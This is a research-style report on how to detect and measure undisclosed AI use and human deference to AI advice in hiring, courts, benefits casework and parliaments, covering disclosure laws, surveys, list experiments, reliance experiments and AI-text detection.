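The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, wants the state to drop the consistency test. Writing for the Chamber, Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the test confuses correlation with causation and applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same answer as the tool. He is right that the test would cover too much. A tool might recommend rejecting 300 applicants, and a recruiter who reads every file might reject 270 of them. If she would have rejected 260 of those anyway, the tool changed only ten outcomes, but the draft would presume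 that it influenced all 270.

That mistake does little harm, though. The employer has to send some unnecessary notices or keep a record of the recruiter's reasons, which it should have anyway. The opposite mistake leaves ten people unaware that they lost the job because of a program. With a presumption, nobody has to prove what the recruiter was thinking, and employers have a reason to record reviews when they happen.

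The draft would also make notices more useful by requiring organisations to name the sources of the personal data they used, including specific data brokers, and to give people their score or rank on request. Crenshaw objects that tracing every source may be impossible and that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a fraud model operates. The second objection is reasonable for fraud checks but weaker for a job applicant's ranking. The campaign group EPIC and two allies asked the state for stronger rules.

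A business that wrongly decides Colorado's law does not apply will risk little at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 companies get 60 days to correct a violation unless it was deliberate or repeated, according to 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. Crenshaw quotes a letter in which the department says it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The presumption also does not help with tools that the law excludes. Ogletree Deakins notes that the law excludes general-purpose language models if their suppliers do not market them for consequential decisions and their terms of use prohibit such decisions. On that description, a manager who breaks a chatbot's terms by using it to rank applicants might have no duty to tell the applicants.

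### What compliance checks have found

In the best-known check of a disclosure law, *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students looked for the documents required by Local Law 144 as a job applicant would. They checked 391 employers and found bias audits for 18 (about 5%) and notices to candidates for 13 (about 3%).

Wright and colleagues emphasise that those figures are not compliance rates. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, may not use a hiring tool, or may have decided that its tool does not substantially assist anyone. The term "null compliance" refers to the fact that researchers cannot tell these possibilities apart by searching websites. The share of covered employers that published an audit could therefore be anywhere from under 5%, if all 391 used tools that the law covers, to 100%, if only those 18 did.

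In *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, the New York State Comptroller (2025) examined the work of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They had not established that the law covered each employer's tool, but so large a difference still suggests that the city's review was superficial.

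The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff misdirected three-quarters of them. Better call handling would have a limited effect, because an applicant who never got a notice has little reason to suspect there is anything to complain about.

Britain has had similar trouble with its register of government algorithms. In February 2024, ministers said central departments must publish a record of any tool that has a significant influence on decisions affecting the public, or that interacts directly with the public. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee (2025), in *Use of AI in Government*, found only 33 records on the register in January 2025. This count has the same weakness as the New York figures, because nobody knows how many tools should have been registered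 and departments decide for themselves what counts as significant influence.

SB 524 is too recent for there to be much evidence on compliance. EFF said it would monitor whether California's police comply, but warned that outsiders often cannot tell whether a department uses AI to write reports at all. Counting the reports that include the required sentence would have the same problem as in New York, because when a report lacks the sentence, the officer may have written it without AI or may have illegally failed to disclose its use.

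A better check would start from records of use, as The Washington Post did with Miami's face searches. California's police agencies now have to keep an audit trail for every report that a covered program drafts. An auditor could take a month's entries, pull the matching reports and count how many carry the disclosure sentence. Similarly, New York's auditors could ask suppliers which employers in the city had switched on applicant scoring, then look for those employers' notices.

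## Surveys and experiments on why people hide AI use

Few offices keep the audit trail that California now requires of its police, so researchers usually have to ask officials how often they use AI. But an official who hides AI use from a boss or a litigant may also hide it from a researcher.

### What federal judges reported

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a random sample of US federal judges about their AI use. The researchers, mostly from Northwestern University, worked with the New York City Bar Association. In December 2025 they emailed a five-minute questionnaire to 502 of the 1,738 active judges, sampling bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges in proportion to their numbers. The response rate was 22.3% (112 judges).

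Of those who replied, 61.6% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Among the 110 judges who answered the question about how they used AI, the most common use was legal research, at 30%. Two judges (1.8%) said they used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions, and 2.7% said they used it to edit them. 4.5% used it to "inform decisions", and 1.8% to "make decisions".

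The researchers report a margin of error of 9 percentage points for a question on which judges split evenly. Only two judges admitted to AI drafting, but the true rate could be as high as about 6% because of sampling error alone. Even that figure assumes that the judges who replied resemble those who did not.

### Silence and fear of exposure

Because 390 judges did not reply, the share of AI users in the whole sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of those judges had used AI, to 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but 45% or 75% would be. The drafting figure is even more sensitive to nonresponse. If one in ten of the judges who did not reply used AI to draft filed documents, the rate for the whole sample would be about 8%, more than four times the reported rate.

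Jaitley and colleagues accept that the bias could run either way, since AI users may have replied out of interest or stayed silent to avoid revealing their use. Each bias could have affected different answers. A judge has little reason to be embarrassed about trying the AI search in Westlaw, a standard legal database, so enthusiasts may have inflated the 61.6%. Judges have more reason to hide drafting an order with a chatbot, so fear probably lowered the 1.8%.

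Judges had reason to be careful in their answers. The questionnaire went out six weeks after Judges Wingate and Neals had explained their AI errors to the federal courts' administrative office. The researchers promised confidentiality but required an email address for quality control. One judge said of publishing an opinion with invented citations, "I'd have to give serious consideration to resigning."

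Some answers also contradict each other. Fifteen judges who had reported using a listed tool, three of them weekly, ticked "I don't use AI in my work" two questions later. The researchers suggest that they did so by mistake, because they use AI infrequently, or both. These fifteen were more than a fifth of the self-reported users, and ticking that box excluded them from the count of judges who draft with AI.

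The survey also asked judges about AI use by their staff, and 45% said that nobody else in their chambers used it. Several wrote that they did not know. Neals could have sincerely answered that nobody else did, because his intern used ChatGPT without telling anyone.

### Employees and academic authors

The best-known workplace figure comes from a 2025 study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 57% of employees admit to hiding their AI use and presenting its output as their own work. The school's *Media and Events* reports that the workplace results cover more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. These percentages probably describe employees who use AI rather than all employees, because 66% reported relying on AI output without checking it, which is more than the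 58% of employees who intentionally use AI at work.

The 57% mixes deliberate concealment with not mentioning AI use. An employee who has an AI assistant rewrite an email and sends it under her own name has presented AI-generated work as her own, but she may never have thought of it as a secret. HRD's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* describes the same 57% as people who were not transparent about their AI use or avoided revealing it. KPMG (2025) reports that 50% of workers in the United States had presented AI content as their own, and KPMG's summary for China gives 87%. This difference is also hard to interpret, because Chinese workers may conceal more or may be less ashamed to admit it.

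Academic authors are a useful comparison because many journals tell them to disclose AI use. *Researchers embrace AI. The disclosure gap is the challenge* (Trivedi, Matricardi and Kaindl, 2026) reports on a 2025 survey of over 1,000 researchers by the publisher Springer Nature. A third said they had never disclosed their AI use when submitting or publishing, while on average 39% said they always did. In medicine, 70% said they always disclosed and only 9% never did, so disclosure habits seem to depend a good deal on the field's norms. Some of those who never disclosed may have had nothing to disclose, since only 69% of respondents used AI even occasionally.

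Published papers contain far fewer disclosures than these answers would suggest. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) reports that researchers at Peking University found an explicit disclosure in only 76 of more than 75,000 papers, although 70% of the journals had rules on disclosure. Even among papers whose wording made the researchers suspect AI use, only one in 40 contained a disclosure. Part of the gap is innocent, because most publishers do not require authors to disclose copy-editing, but people probably also overstate how open they are.

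People who disclose AI use tend to admit to the milder uses. Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, cites a study in which about 80% of disclosures were for proofreading or editing and only about 3.5% were for generating text. The judges similarly reported plenty of legal research and almost no drafting, which may reflect how they use AI or only how they prefer to describe it.

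### The list experiment

List experiments let survey respondents admit misconduct without exposing themselves. Respondents read several statements and report only how many are true of them, not which ones.

Suppose a researcher randomly divides 200 benefits caseworkers into two equal groups and asks each person only how many statements on a list are true of them. The first group reads three harmless statements, such as "I cycled to work this week". The second group reads the same three plus a fourth, "I have used a chatbot to write a decision letter without telling anyone". A caseworker in the second group who answers "two" doesn't reveal which two are true. If the first group's average is 1.40 and the second's is 1.65, the researcher can attribute the extra 0.25 to the fourth statement, because random assignment makes the groups alike on average. The estimate is therefore that about 25%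 of the caseworkers have secretly used a chatbot to write a decision letter.

Respondents lose this protection if all four statements apply to them, because answering "four" reveals that the sensitive one is true. Researchers therefore include a harmless statement that most people will reject. They also have to assume that the sensitive statement does not change how people count the others.

Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, ran a list experiment with 1,386 students at a Vietnamese university in May 2023. Students who saw four harmless statements agreed with 1.821 of them on average. Another group saw the same list plus a statement about having cheated with ChatGPT in assignments or tests, and agreed with 2.058 on average. The difference implies that 23.7% had cheated this way. When the researchers asked the first group directly,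 only 9.6% admitted it.

The students were much more open about future cheating than past cheating. Asked directly, 22.5% said they intended to cheat with ChatGPT, about the same as the 21.6% estimated from the list experiment. The university can fail or expel students for having cheated but not for planning to, so fear of punishment would explain the difference well.

A newer study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), found little sign of hiding. It surveyed 2,500 people who take part in paid studies on Prolific. When asked directly, 11.3% said they had used AI to help complete a study. The list experiment gave 14.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The statement about AI use in this study did not say that it broke any rule, whereas the one in the Vietnamese study used the word "cheated",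 so the Prolific participants were admitting to less.

*Unbiased and Accurate* (2025) describes list experiments as "substantially less precise" than direct questions. The harmless statements add random variation to every answer. Even with over 900 students in the comparison, the Vietnamese estimate of 23.7% has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. If the 112 federal judges had answered a similar list, the margin would have been about 37 points. Even if every active federal judge took part, it would be about 9 points, too wide to measure something that perhaps 2% or 8% of them do.

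Asking people about their peers is simpler, but the answers are harder to interpret. When University of Chicago researchers asked 338 undergraduates about their own AI use and their peers', 60% said they used AI, while 90% thought the average student did, according to The Hechinger Report. The students may have under-reported their own use, overestimated everyone else's, or both.

### Whom people hide it from

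People who conceal AI use often do so selectively. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) describes a survey of 180 users, 62% of whom had kept their use secret at least once. Those who had done so could name the people they wanted to keep it from.

At work, people hide AI use mostly from superiors and clients. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) reports that workers hid it from managers and evaluators but discussed it openly with colleagues. Junior doctors concealed it from their seniors but admitted it to other trainees. Consultants on fixed fees didn't tell clients about the time they saved. One worker said that everyone wanted them to use AI but also to make sure that detection software couldn't detect it. An investigator who asks only the head of an office may therefore get a sincere but false denial, even when many of the staff know about the AI use.

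A field experiment on an online labour platform gives stronger evidence of what people fear. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the researcher randomly varied whether human-resources evaluators could see how far workers relied on AI. The evaluators' opinions helped decide who was invited back for better-paid work. Being watched could make workers use AI less, even though their performance suffered. They worried that relying on it would make them look unsure of their own judgment. Judges and loan officers might well feel this more strongly because their job is to exercise judgment, though nobody in the experiment had such a job.

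### The cost of admitting it

The fear has some basis. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, legal analysts, hiring managers and investors. Participants judged people or firms in situations such as a professor grading work or an applicant writing a cover letter. In every experiment, they had less trust in those who disclosed AI use.

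Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that AI had helped with grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. The drop was slightly smaller among people with a favourable view of technology.

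Trust fell furthest when someone else exposed the AI use. Schilke and Reimann conclude that being upfront "may ultimately be a better policy", but that depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in an official by 16 points and exposure would lower it by 32, the latter figure being invented for illustration. An official who cares only about trust then does better by keeping quiet unless the chance of exposure is above one half. In most offices that chance is probably far lower, since few documents contain invented quotations like those that exposed Wingate and Neals.

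Other experiments partly support these results. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins ran a preregistered experiment with 547 people and found a clear "AI penalty" for messages that AI had written or helped to write. Results for news are more mixed. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026) compares no disclosure, a one-line disclosure and a detailed disclosure on political and lifestyle stories with low or high AI involvement. Not every disclosure lowered readers' trust, and around two-thirds of participants preferred the detailed version. The penalty is therefore common but not inevitable, and it may depend on both who discloses the AI use and how much they say.

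These experiments measure how readers, clients and students feel about someone they could often replace. But a defendant cannot choose another judge, and a court order binds him whether or not he trusts it. An official who discloses AI use is more likely to worry about an appeal, a complaint or press coverage than about losing trust, and none of these experiments measures those concerns.

### Answers compared with chat logs

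People seldom confess to something embarrassing that they have not done, so an admission is good evidence of AI use. If respondents understood the question, the number of admissions is a rough minimum for how many of them used AI. At least two federal judges have said they used AI to draft filed documents. Denials are weaker evidence, because people may hide their use, forget it, fail to recognise the AI inside ordinary software, or not know what a subordinate did.

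Chat histories give some idea of how large the undercount can be. Sehgal and colleagues obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific participants who used it at least weekly, and matched the chats by time to the studies each participant had completed. Of these participants, 68% had used ChatGPT to help answer a study at least once. About 63% of respondents in the separate survey were also weekly users. If they behaved like the participants who shared their histories, about 43% of the survey sample would have used AI on a study, three times the list experiment's estimate. The comparison is rough because the participants who shared their histories had completed an average of about 1,750 studies, which gave them many chances to use ChatGPT once and later forget doing so.

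Yet AI assistance appeared in only 1% of the 712,930 submissions. The share of people who have ever used AI is therefore a poor measure of the share of work it affects, and the finding that over 60% of responding judges have used AI doesn't show how many orders it has shaped. In addition, 5% of the participants accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. If AI drafting in the courts is similarly concentrated, a few chambers may produce most of it, and a survey with 112 replies could easily miss them all.

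## Experiments on how far reviewers follow AI advice

When an official has seen an AI's output, the record names her whether or not she decided for herself, and a human name reassures people. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to assess sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants thought algorithms were less fair than human judges, but the gap vanished when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, though among Black liberals it only narrowed. Public confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the named person made the decision. Experiments provide better evidence because researchers can change the advice and see whether the decisions change with it.

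### Weight of advice

If the decision is a number, researchers can measure a person's reliance on the AI as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a loan officer thinks an applicant has a 40% chance of defaulting. The AI's estimate is 20%, and the officer revises his to 25%. He has moved 15 points out of a possible 20, so the weight he gave the advice is (25 − 40) ÷ (20 − 40) = 0.75. The weight would be 0 if he had ignored the advice and 1 if he had adopted it completely.

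*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes that the ratio can fall outside this range and becomes unstable when the advice is close to the initial estimate. If the officer had started at 21% and ended at 18%, the weight would be 3, although he had barely changed his mind. If he had started at the AI's 20%, the weight could not be calculated, yet the AI's agreement might have stopped him from looking further.

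The formula also needs an initial estimate, which case files rarely contain. Most consequential decisions are yes or no. To study these, researchers show the advice in a random selection of cases, or vary what it recommends, and compare the decisions. This measures how much a group of reviewers relies on the advice.

### Biased advice in hiring

In a University of Washington experiment, people followed the AI's recommendations very closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 575 people online to shortlist candidates for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner, and got usable data from 528. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unsuited, so anyone paying attention had to choose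 two candidates from one group and one from the other.

Participants chose candidates for the first job without AI, then saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely one-sided. For the well-paid jobs, the researchers estimated that participants favoured white candidates 49% of the time without AI. The figure rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only other candidates. With moderate bias, participants favoured white candidates 75% of the time, close to the AI's 74%.

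Even people who rated the recommendations as poor followed them. When the AI recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these sceptics became about 45 points less likely to favour white ones. So a recruiter's sincere statement that she paid little attention to the software is weak evidence that it didn't affect her.

The design probably exaggerates how much recruiters would defer to the AI, because the four candidates were equally good and participants could follow its advice without choosing a worse one. A recruiter might well resist advice to reject an obviously better applicant. Probably few participants were professional recruiters, although hiring experience made no detectable difference to the results.

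Professionals do not seem to screen out biased advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission in which 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. According to the EU Policy Lab (2025), the professionals were just as likely to follow an AI that was not programmed for fairness as one that was.

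### Risk scores in bail hearings

Judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, relied on their software much less. That software, the Public Safety Assessment, uses an arrested person's criminal history and age to score the risk that he will miss court or commit a new crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation to release him without payment or to require cash bail. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls the Dane County study the first randomised field trial of such a tool's effect on judicial decisions.

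The trial assigned cases over 30 months between 2017 and 2019, according to *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025). A court employee numbered the cases as they came in, which in effect randomised whether the judge received the score. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020).

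*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from 1,891 of these cases. The researchers knew the recommendation in every case, even when the judge did not see it. Judges' decisions differed from it in 30.1% of cases when they had not seen it and in 24.5% when they had. The difference is 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0, so the true effect probably lies between about 2 and 10 points.

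Judges agreed with the software three-quarters of the time when they saw its scores and 70% of the time when they didn't. An auditor who had only the files with scores would see only the first figure, and might conclude that the judges were deferring to the software. Colorado's draft presumption would treat all of these agreements as signs of influence because the outcomes match.

The judges also had good reason to depart from the recommendations. Seeing the score did not make their decisions more accurate, and the score alone did worse than the judges, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

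A second trial of the same tool, in Utah, produced a similar shift. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests in four counties, where judges made the initial bail decision from written files, without a hearing or argument from lawyers. The judges were harsher than the software. In 52.7% of all cases decided without the score, they imposed cash bail although the software recommended release. When they had seen the score, that share was 46.1%. Disagreements in either direction, including the much rarer cases in which judges were more lenient, fell 6 points, from 57.7% to 51.7%.

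### Caseworkers and judges with chatbots

A chatbot gives advice in fluent sentences, which may be harder to dismiss than a score. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbot advice with 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles non-profits that help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question, and the researchers had decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

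The chatbot raised average accuracy from 49% to 70%. To isolate the effect of bad advice, the researchers looked at 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion. The control group got 38% of these right, compared with 73% for caseworkers who saw a correct suggestion and 18.5% for those who saw a wrong one. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy most on easy questions, from 75% to 30%. Many caseworkers evidently gave up answers they would have got right on their own.

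Caseworkers also could not tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one. The correlation between the chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04. How often a caseworker followed its suggestions depended mostly on that person's own tendency to agree.

These results are more relevant to public offices than the Washington ones because the participants did this work for a living and each question had a right answer. But the researchers had asked them not to consult Google or other tools, no client stood to lose benefits, and more than a third of the participants failed an attention check. Caseworkers might catch more errors when they can consult the policy manual and fewer when the waiting room is full.

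The largest trial with judges, *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), measured productivity. It randomly gave some of 1,559 Pakistani trial judges access to JudgeGPT, a chatbot built on the country's statutes and rulings. Judges who also received training specific to the tool used it about four times as much as those who had only a general course on technology and law. A district with a typical share of judges who had both the tool and the training resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases. Appeals fell slightly, which is mildly reassuring but is weak evidence about reliance, since a litigant who doesn't know that a chatbot suggested a precedent is unlikely to appeal on that ground.

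### Why the results differ

One-sided advice moved the Washington participants by about 40 points, wrong suggestions moved the caseworkers by about 20, and the risk score moved judges by about 6. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gaps to a single cause, but time pressure, the burden of overriding the AI, expertise and the order of events all plausibly contribute.

The Washington participants had under a minute per CV, a limit the researchers chose to match real recruitment. People in a hurry take shortcuts, such as following a recommendation. Cigna's doctors allegedly had far less time. But wrong suggestions also misled the Los Angeles caseworkers, who took a median of about 37 seconds per question with the chatbot and 38 without it. A normal pace therefore does not show that the reviewer reached an independent view.

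A bail judge can disregard a score without permission, but an insurance examiner who has a daily quota and must write a paragraph to justify each override has good reason to agree with the software. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding should not harm reviewers' careers where managers measure throughput. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, identifies as mistaken the assumption that human operators have the authority to decide (EDPS, 2025). Social pressure can also discourage reliance on AI. In the online labour experiment described earlier, workers used AI less when evaluators could see how much they relied on it.

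Expertise gives limited protection against wrong AI advice. Years of experience made little difference to the caseworkers' scores. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot's answer was wrong, people who considered themselves familiar with the subject did worse, as did those who trusted chatbots more.

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) summarises research finding that people who form an estimate before receiving advice tend to stick to it, often too much. An employer could use this tendency by making recruiters record a view before they see the score, which would also provide the initial estimate needed to calculate the weight of advice. But recruiters would then resist good advice too. Even caseworkers whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time scored only 76%.

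Reliance can also change over years, which a half-hour experiment cannot detect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted their decisions to a new risk tool and then gradually returned to their earlier practice.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can run a similar experiment on its own staff by adding cases with wrong AI recommendations to their review queue and counting how many they correct. The ICO's *Human review*, a guide for organisations that use AI, suggests a version called "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information.

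Ms Hale's loan application would make a good test case. Auditors could copy it under an invented name, with payslips from two jobs totalling $3,700 a month, a "verified income" of $2,900 and an amber flag suggesting refusal. A loan officer who opens the payslips can find the error, but one who declines the application after forty seconds has probably missed it.

Two experts should independently agree on the right answer to a case before auditors use it, as they did for the Los Angeles questions. Some recommendations should wrongly favour the applicant, because otherwise a reviewer who refuses nearly everyone would score well. Other reviewers should get the same files with no recommendation. Without that comparison, auditors would mistake reviewers' ignorance for reliance on the AI. The Los Angeles control group, which had no chatbot, got 62% of the hardest-hit questions wrong.

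A sample of 100 planted errors is enough to distinguish an office that catches most errors from one that lets most of them pass. The usual margin of error for a proportion p from n cases is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so if reviewers correct 60 of the 100 errors, the estimate is 60%, give or take about 10 points. Reducing the margin to 5 points could take up to 385 cases. Measuring the difference between reviewers with and without the AI's recommendation to within 10 points takes about 190 cases in each group.

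Those figures assume every case is independent, but one careless reviewer will miss many errors. If ten reviewers handle ten planted cases each and the correlation between one person's results is 0.1, the 100 cases provide about as much information as 53 independent ones. Auditors should therefore spread the cases over many reviewers or nearly double the total. They should also be cautious about disciplining individuals, because a reviewer who catches five out of ten errors might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%.

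Planted cases must also be rare, or staff will start looking for them. If one in every 50 files is planted, an office needs 10,000 files to run 200 tests. An office that handles 2,000 files a year would get 40 tests and a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so small offices may have to pool their results.

Auditors should never attach a wrong recommendation to a live application, because a reviewer who misses it would harm a real person. They can use invented applicants, or closed cases with the identifying details changed. A hidden tag must stop each test decision before it produces a letter, payment or credit file entry, and keep it out of the software's training data. The contact details in test files must lead back to the auditors so that no reviewer telephones a stranger's employer. Managers should allow staff time for the extra files, or real applicants will wait longer.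 If reviewers miss many of the planted errors, the organisation should reopen real cases that the same team recently decided.

An audit like this tests only for errors that a careful reader could find in the file. It can't show how much a recommendation sways people in borderline cases with no agreed answer, where reliance may matter most.

### One past decision

The Los Angeles figures do not show that the chatbot caused a particular mistake, even when a caseworker in the experiment saw a wrong suggestion and then gave a wrong answer. Out of 1,000 answers given after a wrong suggestion, about 815 would be wrong, compared with about 620 without a suggestion. The suggestions therefore caused at least 195 of the 815 mistakes, or 24%. They could have caused at most 380, or 47%, if they misled everyone who would otherwise have been right. A mistake picked at random from the 815 would therefore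 more likely than not have happened without the chatbot.

In the Washington experiment, when the AI recommended only white candidates for well-paid jobs and the participant favoured them, the same calculation gives a 45% to 56% chance that the AI made the difference in a particular choice. The AI's effect here was the strongest in any of these studies, but the chance is still about even because half the participants would have favoured white candidates without it.

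A real official differs from these participants in training, workload and what she stands to lose, so the percentages do not apply to her. An audit of her own office in the month of her decision would be more relevant, but it would only give a rate for the whole office, and a team that misses 80% of planted errors may still have read her file carefully. To show that the AI's recommendation changed her decision, an investigator needs evidence from the case itself, such as a note of what she thought before she saw the recommendation.

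## Detecting AI-written text in official documents

If a language model drafted a judgment or a refusal letter, the wording may be evidence of it. An AI-text detector can look for that evidence years later without the author's help. Most readers cannot reliably recognize AI text. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, cite studies in which people who tried to tell AI text from human text were right only 50% to 55% of the time.

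### Word probabilities and trained classifiers

A language model writes by estimating how likely each possible next word is. Some detectors run a finished passage through a language model to measure how predictable each word was. For example, almost any model would rate "custody" as very likely after "the judge remanded the defendant in". The usual measure is perplexity, which is low when the words are predictable. AI programs tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests that a passage is AI-written.

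These methods work best with access to the inner workings of the model that wrote the text. Many leading models are closed, so the detector has to use another model as a stand-in, which makes detection less reliable (Liang 2026, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing*).

Low perplexity can also be a sign of plain writing. Liang and co-workers ran seven early detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test, and the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays as AI-written. The same detectors made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. When the researchers used ChatGPT to simplify the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors wrongly flagged more of them, so limited vocabulary probably caused much of the error on the non-native speakers' essays.

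Trained classifiers learn from examples whose origin is known. Suvanto and colleagues built a simple one that gives every word and pair of words a weight and adds the weights up:

score = b + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Here f is how often a word or pair occurs in the text, w is its weight, and b is a constant. The classifier labels a text "AI" if its score is zero or more. In British parliamentary texts, "United Kingdom" is more typical of AI and "UK" is more typical of people. No single word determines the label. For example, a statement about whaling contained "constructive", which counts strongly towards AI, but the statement's total score was −11.8 and the classifier correctly labelled it human.

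Commercial detectors are mostly neural networks, whose workings are much harder to inspect. One, Pangram, splits a document into sections, classifies each and reports what fraction looks AI-written. Jabarian and Imas compared Pangram with three other detectors in a 2025 working paper. According to Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026), only Pangram kept its false positive rate to 0.5% or less without losing accuracy. It flagged almost no human text and missed between 0.5% and 3.8% of AI text. But the test did not include legal documents, as Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out.

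Rewriting AI text can defeat any of these methods.

### Estimating a share without labelling documents

An auditor who wants to know how much of a court's output AI has written does not need to identify the individual documents. Liang treats a collection as a mixture of two kinds of writing:

(1 − α)P + αQ

Researchers can estimate α, the share of a collection of documents that AI wrote, from how often people use particular words (P) and how often a language model uses them (Q). They estimate P by counting words in documents from before ChatGPT. They estimate Q by giving a language model the instructions that the human writers had and counting the words in its answers. They then find the α that makes the words in the new collection most probable, which for texts x₁ to xₙ is the value that maximizes the sum of log[(1 − α)P(xᵢ) + αQ(xᵢ)].

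Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 11% of AI sentences, and an auditor finds it in 200 of 10,000 new sentences, or 2%. This result implies that AI wrote about 10% of the sentences, because 90% of 1% plus 10% of 11% is 2%. About 110 of the 200 sentences would come from AI and 90 from people, but the auditor could not tell which. If the auditor picked one and accused its author of using AI, the accusation would have about a 45% chance of being wrong. The estimate for the whole collection, however, would have a margin of error of only about 3 percentage points. Real estimates combine many words, which improves them further.

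Estimates of the share of AI-written text in a whole collection are more reliable than judgments about single texts because chance errors about individual sentences largely cancel out. Liang tested the method on peer reviews of computer science papers, mixing human and AI reviews in known proportions. The estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true proportion. Three detectors that classify texts one at a time gave almost the same estimate whatever the true proportion was.

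The method estimated that AI had written or substantially changed 10.6% of the sentences in real reviews from one 2024 conference. The estimated share was higher in reviews submitted within three days of the deadline. An auditor could similarly compare a court's documents from busy and quiet months.

Errors in the same direction do not cancel out. If people start using a word more often for reasons unrelated to AI, the method will count the increase as AI writing.

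### Watermarks

The company that runs a language model can make its text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. In one common design, a secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before each new word, and the model chooses green words slightly more often. If half of all words are green, a person writing 200 words would use about 100 green ones. Fewer than one in 50,000 such passages would contain at least 130 green words by chance.

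Watermarks are still of little use for checking official documents in 2026. Only the model's provider can build one in, as Liang notes, and the checker needs a program that recognises it. A document without a watermark may also come from a model that doesn't add one. Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, still describe watermarking as a proposal for policing research papers, and warn that a scheme strong enough to work would be invasive. Planted markers don't need the provider's involvement, because the person who sends a document adds them.

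### Parliamentary texts in Britain and Sweden

Suvanto and colleagues looked for AI-generated text in written statements to the UK Parliament and in motions by members of the Swedish parliament. For each country, they took 1,400 texts from before ChatGPT, had Google's Gemini summarise them, and then had a language model write a new text from each summary. They chose this method because a politician using AI might well start from a few key points. They trained classifiers to tell the original texts from the generated ones, and the classifiers labelled about 95% of British and 97% of Swedish test paragraphs correctly.

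They then ran the classifiers on 4,209 British and 13,565 Swedish texts from 2021 to April 2026. The earliest texts predate ChatGPT, so any flags on them are presumably false positives.

| | UK, 2021 | UK, early 2026 | Sweden, 2021–22 | Sweden, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as a whole | 0.13% | 2.1% | 0.03% | 6.5% |
| At least one paragraph flagged | 2.35% | 15.5% | 0.99% | 9.4% |

The whole-text results are more convincing. In each country, the classifier flagged only one text from the earliest period. A search for the names of AI programs and related terms found no text that disclosed AI use, although the guidelines recommending disclosure are not binding.

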